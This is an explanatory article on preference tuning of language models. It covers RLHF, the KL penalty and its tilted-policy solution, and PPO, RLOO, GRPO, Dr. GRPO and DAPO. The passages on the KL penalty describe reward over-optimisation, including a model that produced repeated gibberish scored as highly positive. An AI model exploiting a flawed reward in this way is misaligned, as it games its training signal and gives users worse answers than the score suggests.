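# PPO, DPO and the KL penalty in preference tuning of language models

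## What is a language model trained to do when it is tuned on preferences?

Preference tuning is a late stage in training large language models. Developers collect judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better, then adjust the model to give more answers like the better ones. When people supply the judgements, the procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Other AI systems can also supply them.

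Two methods dominate the field. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017, has the model write answers during training and reinforces the ones that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization*, by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the scoring step and trains directly on the preference judgements. Both methods aim to maximise a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers hope that it guards against over-optimisation, where a model keeps gaining on an imperfect reward while its answers get worse, and against a loss of variety, where a tuned model gives much the same answer every time.

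### From imitation to comparison

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for any prompt x the model defines a distribution over complete answers y. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that picks actions in situations. The term is also used for language models, where the prompt is the situation, the answer is the action, and the model is the policy, written π(y|x).

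A pretrained language model continues text the way Internet text would continue, which is often not what a user wants. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to sample prompts and training raises the probability the model assigns to those answers. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), this stage used about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations from a team of about 40 contractors.

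Training a model to imitate demonstrations has limits. Good demonstrations are expensive, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer that someone could write out. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, add that the training signal does not distinguish inventing a fact from choosing the wrong synonym, since both are just departures from the demonstration.

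Comparing two answers is easier than writing a good one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) also found that comparisons worked better than ratings from 1 to 10, which they gave up because good labellers used the scale differently and their scores drifted as the model changed. So the standard unit of data is the preference pair, two answers to one prompt with one marked as preferred. Labellers can produce many pairs at once by ranking several answers. Those who worked on InstructGPT ranked four to nine at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

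To turn pairs into a score, most work relies on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which also serves to rate sports teams from their results. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a labeller preferring answer y_w to answer y_l depends only on the difference:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = exp(r(x, y_w)) / (exp(r(x, y_w)) + exp(r(x, y_l))) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

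Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Labellers split evenly between two answers with equal rewards. They prefer the answer with the higher reward 73% of the time when the difference is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. The difference in reward is the log-odds that labellers prefer the higher-reward answer.

The reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers usually take the SFT model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Stiennon and colleagues trained one on about 65,000 comparisons of summaries. A summariser with 1.3 billion parameters, tuned against this reward model, beat the human-written reference summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size did so in 43%.

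The formula uses only differences between rewards, so the data don't determine where zero falls on the scale. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. Therefore, if an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another prompt scores 1, this doesn't show that the first answer is better. Developers choose the zero by convention. For example, Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0.

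A more serious problem is that the Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement between labellers as noise around one reward that everybody shares. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement is surely carelessness, but some must come from people wanting different things, and the reward model averages over both. Training then optimizes the language model heavily for this proxy reward, which was fitted to a limited set of comparisons by a limited set of people.

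### The objective

If a developer maximised only the expected proxy reward, the best possible policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, or share it among the answers tied for the top. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and a perfect search, because spreading probability over several good answers does not raise the expected reward. They accept that there is a case for needing only the single best answer in a task such as translation, but hold that the spread of probabilities still has uses, such as measuring the model's uncertainty.

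The remedy is to charge for divergence. For two distributions P and Q over answers, the KL divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

or in words, the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken over samples from P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At a divergence of 1 nat, a typical sample from P is about 2.7 times as probable under P as under Q. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. People often call it a distance, but it is not symmetric: swapping P and Q changes the number, and sometimes changes it drastically.

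Here π is the model being trained, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that training started from. The reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), is an average over answers that π gives. It becomes large when π often gives answers that the reference model almost never would, but answers that π has stopped giving have little effect on it. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is an average over the reference model's answers, and it grows without limit as π's probability of giving any one of them approaches zero. If the reference model gives two answers half the time each and the tuned model gives only one of them, the reverse KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats, and the forward KL is infinite.

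Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL, with the distribution of the example answers in place of π_ref, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows. Preference tuning uses the reverse KL, which is convenient because estimating it requires only answers sampled from the model being trained and their probabilities under that model and π_ref.

The objective of preference tuning is then to find the policy π that maximises

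J(π) = E(r(x, y)) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E averages over prompts from the training set and answers from π, and the KL term likewise averages over prompts. The weight β sets the exchange rate: each nat of divergence costs β units of reward. Because the divergence is itself an average over π's answers, one can move it inside the reward and score each answer as r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). PPO works with the objective in that form, raising it through small, clipped updates.

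### Where the penalty came from

The idea is older than RLHF and comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent earns rewards but is penalized for any deviation from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to pretrained sequence models. Lambert lists this work under dialogue agents, but its experiments were on melodies and molecules. The researchers trained a recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then tuned it with rewards for following rules of composition, such as staying in key, while a frozen copy of the original network supplied the reference probabilities. In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes fell in excessively repeated stretches. Tuning cut that to almost nothing, and listeners preferred the tuned melodies.

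For comparison, Jaques and colleagues also tuned a network on the rules alone, with no reference. It drifted until the original network gave its notes an average log-probability of −3.65, roughly the value for random choice among the 38 possible actions. It had lost everything it had learned from real songs that the rules did not mention. This early work used the penalty because the rules only partly described a good melody, and the pretrained network had learned the rest.

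Ziegler and colleagues carried the penalty over to language, using a version of GPT-2, and gave three reasons for it. First, it acts as an entropy bonus, where entropy measures how spread out the model's answers are. Second, it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. Third, it was part of the task definition in their style tasks, because labellers judged only the style of a continuation and the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues repeated the first two reasons for summaries. The InstructGPT paper gave one reason, which was to mitigate over-optimisation of the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues again cite the accuracy of the reward model and the diversity of the answers. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty in 2026, though it has become less common where a check, such as a passed test, replaces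 the reward model.

The appeals to variety and to fluency correspond to two separate pieces of the formula. Expanding the logarithm gives

−KL(π‖π_ref) = (entropy of π) + E(log π_ref(y|x))

The entropy term rewards a spread of answers, whatever they are, while the average of log π_ref rewards answers to which the reference model assigns high probability, even if there are only a few of them. Some early experiments show the effect of keeping one term without the other.

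Ziegler and colleagues tuned a model for positive sentiment with no KL penalty, and it produced the same string for every context they printed, including "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The sentiment classifier that supplied the reward rated this sort of output 99.97% positive. When they added an entropy bonus without the reference model, the output varied more but was still gibberish. Jaques and colleagues had tried the other half of the KL penalty, adding the reference log-probability to the reward with no entropy term. The optimal policy is then deterministic, making one fixed choice in each situation, which is no use for generating music. They instead sampled from the network's value estimates, and listeners liked those melodies as much as any. The reference term therefore keeps text fluent, and the entropy term stops the optimal policy from becoming deterministic.

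The KL penalty is also meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, but the formula supports this purpose less directly, since the KL term contains no measure of the reward model's errors. This purpose rests on two empirical assumptions, that the errors grow as answers become less like the text labellers judged, and that probability under the reference model is a fair measure of that similarity.

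### The tilted policy

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and the steps are short enough to give in full. Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. Written as sums over answers, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Take out a factor of −β, so that both terms sit in one sum:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β)

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can go into the denominator:

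J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)))

This looks almost like a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to one over all answers, so they are not probabilities. Call their sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π_tilt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting Z π_tilt(y) for the denominator and separating out log Z leaves

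J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_tilt)

Z depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on π, so the only way to raise J is to reduce KL(π‖π_tilt). This divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_tilt, so π_tilt is the unique optimum. It is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. Lambert calls it the reward-tilted reference in the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, hence the name "tilted policy".

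The two KL divergences above are easy to confuse. KL(π‖π_ref) is the penalty, and it is normally above zero even at the optimum. KL(π‖π_tilt) measures how far π still is from the optimum, so it is zero once π gets there.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 1, 1 and 2. With β = 1, we multiply the probabilities of A and B by e (about 2.72) and that of C by e² (about 7.39). The products are 1.90, 0.68 and 0.37, which sum to 2.95. Dividing each product by that sum gives new probabilities of 0.64, 0.23 and 0.13. The same arithmetic at smaller values of β gives the rest of the table.

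| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 0.04 |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 1.28 | 0.28 |
| Tilted, β = 0.1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.99 |

At β = 1, the best answer, C, remains a minority choice, even though labellers would pick it over A or B 73% of the time. Always answering C would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 3.00 for diverging from the reference model by 3.00 nats, for a total of −1.00. The unchanged reference model scores 1.05, and the tilted policy scores 1.08. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the same divergence is only 0.30, and the tilted policy answers C almost every time. C's probability rises sharply as β falls because β sits inside an exponential. C becomes as likely as A when β is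 about 0.38. More generally, an answer becomes as likely as one the reference model favours when its lead in reward equals β times the log of the ratio of their reference probabilities. A and B have equal rewards, so they keep their original ratio of 2.8 to 1 in every row, which affects the variety of answers.

Real divergences tend to be larger than these because the log-ratios add up over the tokens of an answer. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 6 or 10 nats in their two style tasks, where continuations were 24 tokens long.

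The tilted policy depends on the reward and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. With β = 1, doubled rewards give the β = 0.5 row of the table. Jaques and colleagues divided the reward by a constant c and left the penalty unweighted, so their c does exactly what β does here. A value of β therefore means little without the spread of the rewards it is used with. If a developer retrains the reward model and the scores come out twice as far apart, the penalty is half as strong relative to the reward, even though β is unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by normalising their reward model to a variance of 1 on the reference model's answers, and then used β = 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

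By contrast, adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward r leaves the tilted policy unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove this by showing that the extra factor also appears in the normalizer Z and cancels. Preference pairs determine r only up to such an amount, so this ambiguity does not affect the policy.

We need training to approximate the tilted policy because computing it directly requires Z, a sum over every possible answer, and there are far too many answers to enumerate. DPO avoids computing Z by inverting the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. Z then cancels out of each comparison between answers.

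### A reading as Bayesian updating

The tilted policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, a prior times a likelihood, divided by a normalising constant. Korbak and colleagues argue that it should be understood literally as a Bayesian posterior. In their reading, the reference model is the prior over which answers are plausible, and the factor exp(r/β) is the likelihood.

To make this precise, they introduce a yes-or-no event O, roughly "this answer is as it should be", and set its probability given the answer y to exp(r(y)), with β = 1. A probability cannot exceed one, so the rewards must never be positive. Any bounded reward can be made to satisfy this by subtracting its maximum. Bayes' rule then shows that the distribution of answers given O is the tilted policy. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, and the tilted policy is the reference model's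 distribution of answers conditioned on being inoffensive. Training a network towards the tilted policy by reducing KL(π‖π_tilt) is called variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too hard to compute. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which gives a compact proof with β kept explicit, notes that the mathematics was already known in the literature on control as inference.

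On this reading, β sets how much weight the evidence carries. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, setting β = 0.5 amounts to seeing the same evidence twice, and β = 0.1 to seeing it ten times. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes a strong penalty as producing a modest update, and a very weak one as equivalent to taking the observation as absolute truth. When β = 1 and the reward comes straight from a Bradley-Terry model with no rescaling, the odds of C over A under the tilted policy are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds that a labeller prefers C to A.

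Viewing preference tuning as Bayesian inference separates two ways it can go wrong. The target distribution may be bad because the reward doesn't match what people want, or the target may be fine but the trained network approximates it poorly. This view also makes the KL penalty seem less ad hoc, because the penalty brings in the prior that is needed to define the target posterior.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for preference tuning, which seems too strong. They argue that reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates, while methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well. But the two descriptions of the penalised objective are mathematically equivalent, so its success is not evidence for either over the other. Developers who train on verifiable rewards have also since removed the penalty without the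 collapse that the argument predicts. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian interpretation is little help in choosing β, and that it does not yet explain why, in RLHF runs studied by other researchers, reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence.

Either way, training would end at the tilted policy if optimization were perfect and the network could represent any distribution. Ziegler and colleagues tested how close real training comes, using a sentiment classifier to supply the reward. They estimated the tilted policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting each by exp(r/β), then compared it with the reward of PPO-tuned models at the same divergence. After two million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the tuned models' reward was still well below the tilted policy's. Longer training closed most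 of the gap. They could not make the comparison at larger divergences because reweighting would have required too many samples.

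## How does PPO optimise a model against a reward?

PPO moves the model towards the tilted policy in small steps. The model answers a batch of prompts, a reward model scores the answers, and an update makes the tokens of good answers slightly more probable and those of bad answers slightly less probable. The updated model then answers a new batch. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, a training run used two million answers in batches of 1,024, so it repeated this loop about 2,000 times.

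In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues first tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, where a policy repeatedly acts and may receive a reward after each action. To apply PPO to a language model, developers treat each token as an action, and the prompt plus the tokens written so far as the situation in which the model acts.

### Sampling and scoring

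Each step begins with a snapshot of the current policy, π_old, which writes the answers. The reward model reads each finished answer and gives it one score. By convention that score goes to the last token, while every token carries its own share of the KL penalty. Writing y_t for the token at position t and s_t for the prompt and all the tokens before it, the reward at that position is

r_t = −β log(π(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t)), plus r(x, y) if y_t is the last token

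The shares add up to β times the log-ratio for the whole answer, so subtracting them from the reward gives the penalised score from the previous section. If the policy gives a token probability 0.3 where the reference model gave it 0.1, the log-ratio is 1.10, and at β = 0.1 the token lowers the score by 0.11. A token that is less probable under the policy than under the reference model raises it slightly.

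### The policy gradient and the advantage

Let θ stand for the model's weights and R(y) for the penalised score of a whole answer. Training needs the gradient of the average score, which is the direction in which a small change to θ raises the average fastest. For one prompt the average is Σ_y π(y) R(y), and treating R(y) as a fixed number, its gradient is Σ_y R(y) ∇π(y). That is a sum over every possible answer, and it is not an average under π, so sampling cannot estimate it as it stands. The identity ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y) solves the problem:

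∇J = Σ_y π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = E(R(y) ∇log π(y))

This is the policy gradient. Every sampled answer pushes its own log-probability up in proportion to its score, and the average of these pushes is the gradient. (The penalty inside R also depends on θ, but the extra term this creates averages to zero.)

Without adjustment, the estimate is very noisy. If all the answers to a prompt score between 10 and 11, training strongly pushes up the probability of each one, and the noise hides the differences that matter. Subtracting a baseline b, roughly the expected score for that prompt, from each score reduces this noise. The average gradient stays the same because Σ_y π(y) b ∇log π(y) = b ∇Σ_y π(y), and the probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. With a baseline of 10.5, training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

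*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to single tokens. A token cannot affect rewards that came before it, so those drop out too. This leaves the token's advantage, A_t, which is the reward expected from that point on if the model chooses this token, minus the reward expected before it chooses. The gradient becomes the average of Σ_t A_t ∇log π(y_t|s_t).

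In PPO a second network, the value model V, supplies the baseline. It reads the prompt and a partial answer and predicts the total reward still to come, and training fits its predictions to the rewards that followed. PPO implementations usually combine its predictions with the actual rewards by generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

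The general formula also discounts later rewards, but Ziegler and colleagues turned discounting off, and other RLHF work does the same. Each δ_t measures how much the estimated total reward changes when a token is added. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the value model.

In a three-token example, the answer earns a reward of 1 at the end, and the value model predicts 0.4 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.3 before the third. Ignoring the penalty, the three δs are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.7. With λ = 0, these are the advantages, and training discourages the second token only because the value model's prediction fell after it. With λ = 1, each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction, which gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, so training encourages all three tokens. A lower λ makes the estimates less noisy but more affected by the value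 model's errors.

### The clipped update

Sampling answers is expensive, so PPO uses each batch for several updates. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over every batch. After the first update, however, π is no longer the policy that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it clips the ratio to stop the updates from going too far:

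ρ_t = π(y_t|s_t) / π_old(y_t|s_t)

L = E(min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t))

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of the range. Schulman and colleagues suggested ε = 0.2.

Suppose π_old gave a token probability 0.10 and the token has a positive advantage. Raising its probability increases L until the ratio reaches 1.2, at a probability of 0.12. Above that, L is flat in this token's probability, so the token contributes no gradient to raise it further on this batch. If the advantage is negative, the gradient to lower the probability stops at 0.08. Because the formula takes a minimum, clipping applies only when the probability has moved past the limit in the direction the advantage favours. If updates to other tokens have lowered the probability of a token with positive advantage to 0.05, the gradient still raises it.

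Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further, but it does not set a hard limit. All tokens share the same weights, so updates for other tokens can still raise this token's probability above 0.12.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, because training on one task left the robot far worse than random. Clipping matters less for a model that can already write than for these small networks, which were trained from scratch.

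### Two restraints that are easy to confuse

Clipping and the KL penalty both discourage the policy from moving too far, but they compare it with different models. Clipping uses π_old, a snapshot that PPO replaces at every batch, while the penalty uses π_ref, which normally stays the same for the whole run.

Clipping therefore puts almost no limit on where the policy ends up. A token that starts at probability 0.01 and rises by 20% with each batch reaches 0.95 after 25 batches, and the runs described above had about 2,000. The KL penalty does discourage this drift. After those 25 batches, the token's log-ratio to the reference model is 4.56, so at β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.46 from the reward each time the policy uses the token. But the penalty does little to prevent a single large update, because PPO computes it when the answers are sampled, so the penalty for a bad update only appears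 in the next batch.

Some of the confusion goes back to the original PPO paper, in which Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty in place of clipping, with a coefficient β that adapted during training. This penalty was on KL(π_old‖π), the divergence from the latest snapshot of the policy, so it served the same purpose as clipping. It performed slightly worse, with a best average score of 0.74. Those experiments used no reference model because the robot policies started from random weights and had no earlier behaviour worth preserving.

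### Adjusting β during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target divergence and let β vary. After each batch, the controller computes

e = clip((KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. If the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5, clipping reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. That is the largest increase possible, so β needs at least 35 batches to double. The adaptive penalty of Schulman and colleagues could double its coefficient after one batch.

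With a controller, the developer sets a target KL divergence instead of the penalty coefficient β. The tilted policy that training aims at depends on β, so it changes whenever the controller adjusts β, which complicates any comparison with the theory.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports an experiment in which PPO with an adaptive controller started at β = 0.05, and its reward began to fall halfway through training. The paper's explanation is that the policy had moved so far from its starting point that the penalty came to dominate the reward. A slow controller would make this worse, because it reacts late and then keeps raising β while the divergence stays above the target. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward, but at a much higher divergence.

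### Replacing the value model

PPO for language models keeps up to four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The policy and the value model must be trained at the same time, and the value model is typically about as large as the policy. Most later variants remove the value model.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that language models do not need most of PPO's components. PPO was built for policies that start out random, where noisy gradients can ruin training. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each position, so its gradients are much less noisy. Ahmadian and colleagues also see little point in estimating the value of a partial answer, since the reward model scores only complete ones.

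Their experiments on dialogue and summarisation support this. When they varied λ in PPO, λ = 1 gave the highest reward, and the reward fell steadily as they relied more on the value model's predictions. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

They therefore went back to REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, and treated the whole answer as one action. Their preferred version, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples k answers to each prompt and uses the others as the baseline for each one:

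A(y_i) = R(y_i) − (average of R over the other k − 1 answers)

Lambert explains that leaving out the answer's own reward makes the baseline independent of the answer, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

With GPT-4 as the judge, summaries from RLOO with four samples beat the reference summaries 77.9% of the time, against 67.6% for PPO. On a dialogue dataset, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rates were 64.1% for RLOO and 32.0% for PPO. The dialogue result probably exaggerates PPO's weakness, because its answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that the PPO run went wrong. Ahmadian and colleagues relied on simulated judgements throughout and did not study over-optimisation.

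*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, uses the same idea but keeps PPO's clipped ratio. It also drops the value model, both to save memory and because a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token. GRPO samples a group of G answers to each prompt and gives every token of answer i the advantage

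A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, so the penalty becomes part of the advantage. GRPO instead adds it to the loss as a separate term, which keeps the advantage simple but requires a separate estimate of the KL divergence. A variant of GRPO scores each reasoning step separately and sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after that token.

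The researchers used a learned reward model and β = 0.04 to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers to each. Its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. They made only one update per batch, so π still equals π_old when the gradient is computed. Every ratio is therefore exactly 1, and clipping has no effect.

### Dr. GRPO and the cost of normalising

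GRPO divides by the length of each answer and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, though the policy gradient requires neither division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that both have side effects and proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which omits both divisions.

Dividing by length reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 1,000. The penalty per token is −0.01 for the short answer but only −0.001 for the long one. Training therefore favours longer answers when they are wrong and shorter answers when they are right.

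The bias seems to account for part, but not all, of the growth in answer length during reinforcement learning on mathematics, which is often interpreted as the model learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew along with the reward under both methods. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO held the length down and made wrong answers substantially shorter.

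They found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspect the division came from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. The table shows the advantages, before any division by length, for groups of eight answers where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

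| Method | One of eight right: right answer | One of eight right: wrong answer | Four of eight right: right answer | Four of eight right: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1.00 | −0.14 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| GRPO | 2.65 | −0.38 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

RLOO and Dr. GRPO differ only by a constant factor, here 8/7, which a change of learning rate would compensate for. Relative to the medium prompt, GRPO gives the hard prompt about 1.5 times as much weight as the other two methods do. It gives the same extra weight to a prompt that the model nearly always gets right.

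Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes it exactly for large groups. If p is the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly, Dr. GRPO raises the average of p, and GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p. GRPO therefore gives an improvement at success rate p a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. Both objectives are highest when the model answers every prompt correctly, but they weight prompts differently during training. A developer who cares most about the hardest problems might reasonably prefer GRPO's weighting, though the length bias is harder to defend.

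### DAPO and the upper clip

Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University made a different set of changes while trying to reproduce DeepSeek's results. *DAPO* (2025) reports that their first GRPO run on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while DeepSeek had reported 47%. The model's entropy had collapsed early, and the sampled answers in some groups were nearly identical, which left little for GRPO to compare.

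DAPO traces part of the problem to clipping. With ε = 0.2, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. A token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, so clipping never limits its rise. Common tokens can therefore become near-certain while rare ones gain probability slowly. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 but keeps the lower one at 0.2, because loosening it would let rare tokens fall towards zero. The higher limit moves the rare token's ceiling only from 0.012 to 0.0128 in one batch, but at the maximum rate the token reaches 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22.

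DAPO makes several other changes:

- It discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, since all their advantages are zero, and samples more prompts until the batch is full.
- It averages the loss over all the tokens in a group, so that a token counts equally whether its answer is long or short.
- It phases in a penalty for answers longer than 16,384 tokens, up to a cut-off at 20,480.
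- It has no KL penalty.

Together the changes raised the AIME 2024 score from 30% to 50%. The team added them one at a time, and raising the upper clip added 2 points while discarding uninformative groups added 8. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 2 points is less than one problem, and the size of each gain may depend on the order of the changes. Entropy also stopped collapsing with the higher clip, which is better evidence for that change than the 2 points.

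Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping made almost no difference, probably because their policies barely changed between batches. The DAPO runs, by contrast, made 16 updates on each batch of answers with no KL penalty, so the ratios could drift much further from 1.

Discarding groups biases the advantage estimates. Suppose the model solves a prompt 5% of the time. A right answer should then have an advantage of 0.95 before any normalisation. But a group of eight is kept only if it contains at least one right answer, so its average is at least 0.125 and the estimated advantage is at most 0.875. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves more generally that, in the groups that are kept, right answers to hard prompts get too little credit and right answers to easy prompts get too much. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the error without removing it. This result is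 compatible with the claim that Dr. GRPO is unbiased, because that claim is about the average over all groups, including those that contribute nothing.

### A proposal to merge the two restraints

DAPO drops the KL penalty and keeps the clip. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose combining the penalty and the clip in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*. They argue that PPO confines the updated policy to the overlap of two regions, one around the reference model and one around the current policy. As training moves the current policy away from the reference model, the overlap shrinks and excludes high-reward answers, even if the policy could move towards them in small, safe steps.

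Their remedy is to measure both restraints as KL divergences and share one budget between them. With π_t for the current policy at the start of an update, the new policy maximises

E(A(x, y)) − β(α KL(π‖π_ref) + (1 − α) KL(π‖π_t))

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. They prove that the two penalties are equivalent to a single one, measured from a blend of the two models whose probabilities are proportional to π_ref^α π_t^(1−α). Take an answer with probability 0.001 under the reference model and 0.1 under the current policy. With α = 0.1, its probability in the blend is about 0.06 before rescaling. As the policy improves, the point from which the penalty measures moves along with it.

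They tested this in two forms. The simpler one, Dual-PPO, puts both penalties into PPO's advantages. On a helpfulness task, its answers beat the starting model's 88.4% of the time, against 80.9% for PPO. The other, dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR), replaces the policy gradient with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own samples, each weighted by (π_ref/π_t)^α exp(A/β). With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, DAR won an average of 92.4% of comparisons with the starting model over three tasks, against 85.2% for GRPO, 83.5% for RLOO and 78.8% for PPO. Most of DAR's lead over GRPO came from summarisation, where it won 98.3% against GRPO's 83.0%. On harmlessness the two were level. DAR's lead was much smaller in a more conventional test, with a reward model trained on human preferences. There it scored 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares answers to general instructions,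 against 52.3% for RLOO. AI models judged all these comparisons.

The results are good, but the argument about excluded answers seems too strong. The KL penalty sets no hard limit on how far the policy can move, so a large enough difference in reward outweighs it, as it did for answer C. Clipping limits each step, so enough small steps can still reach any policy.

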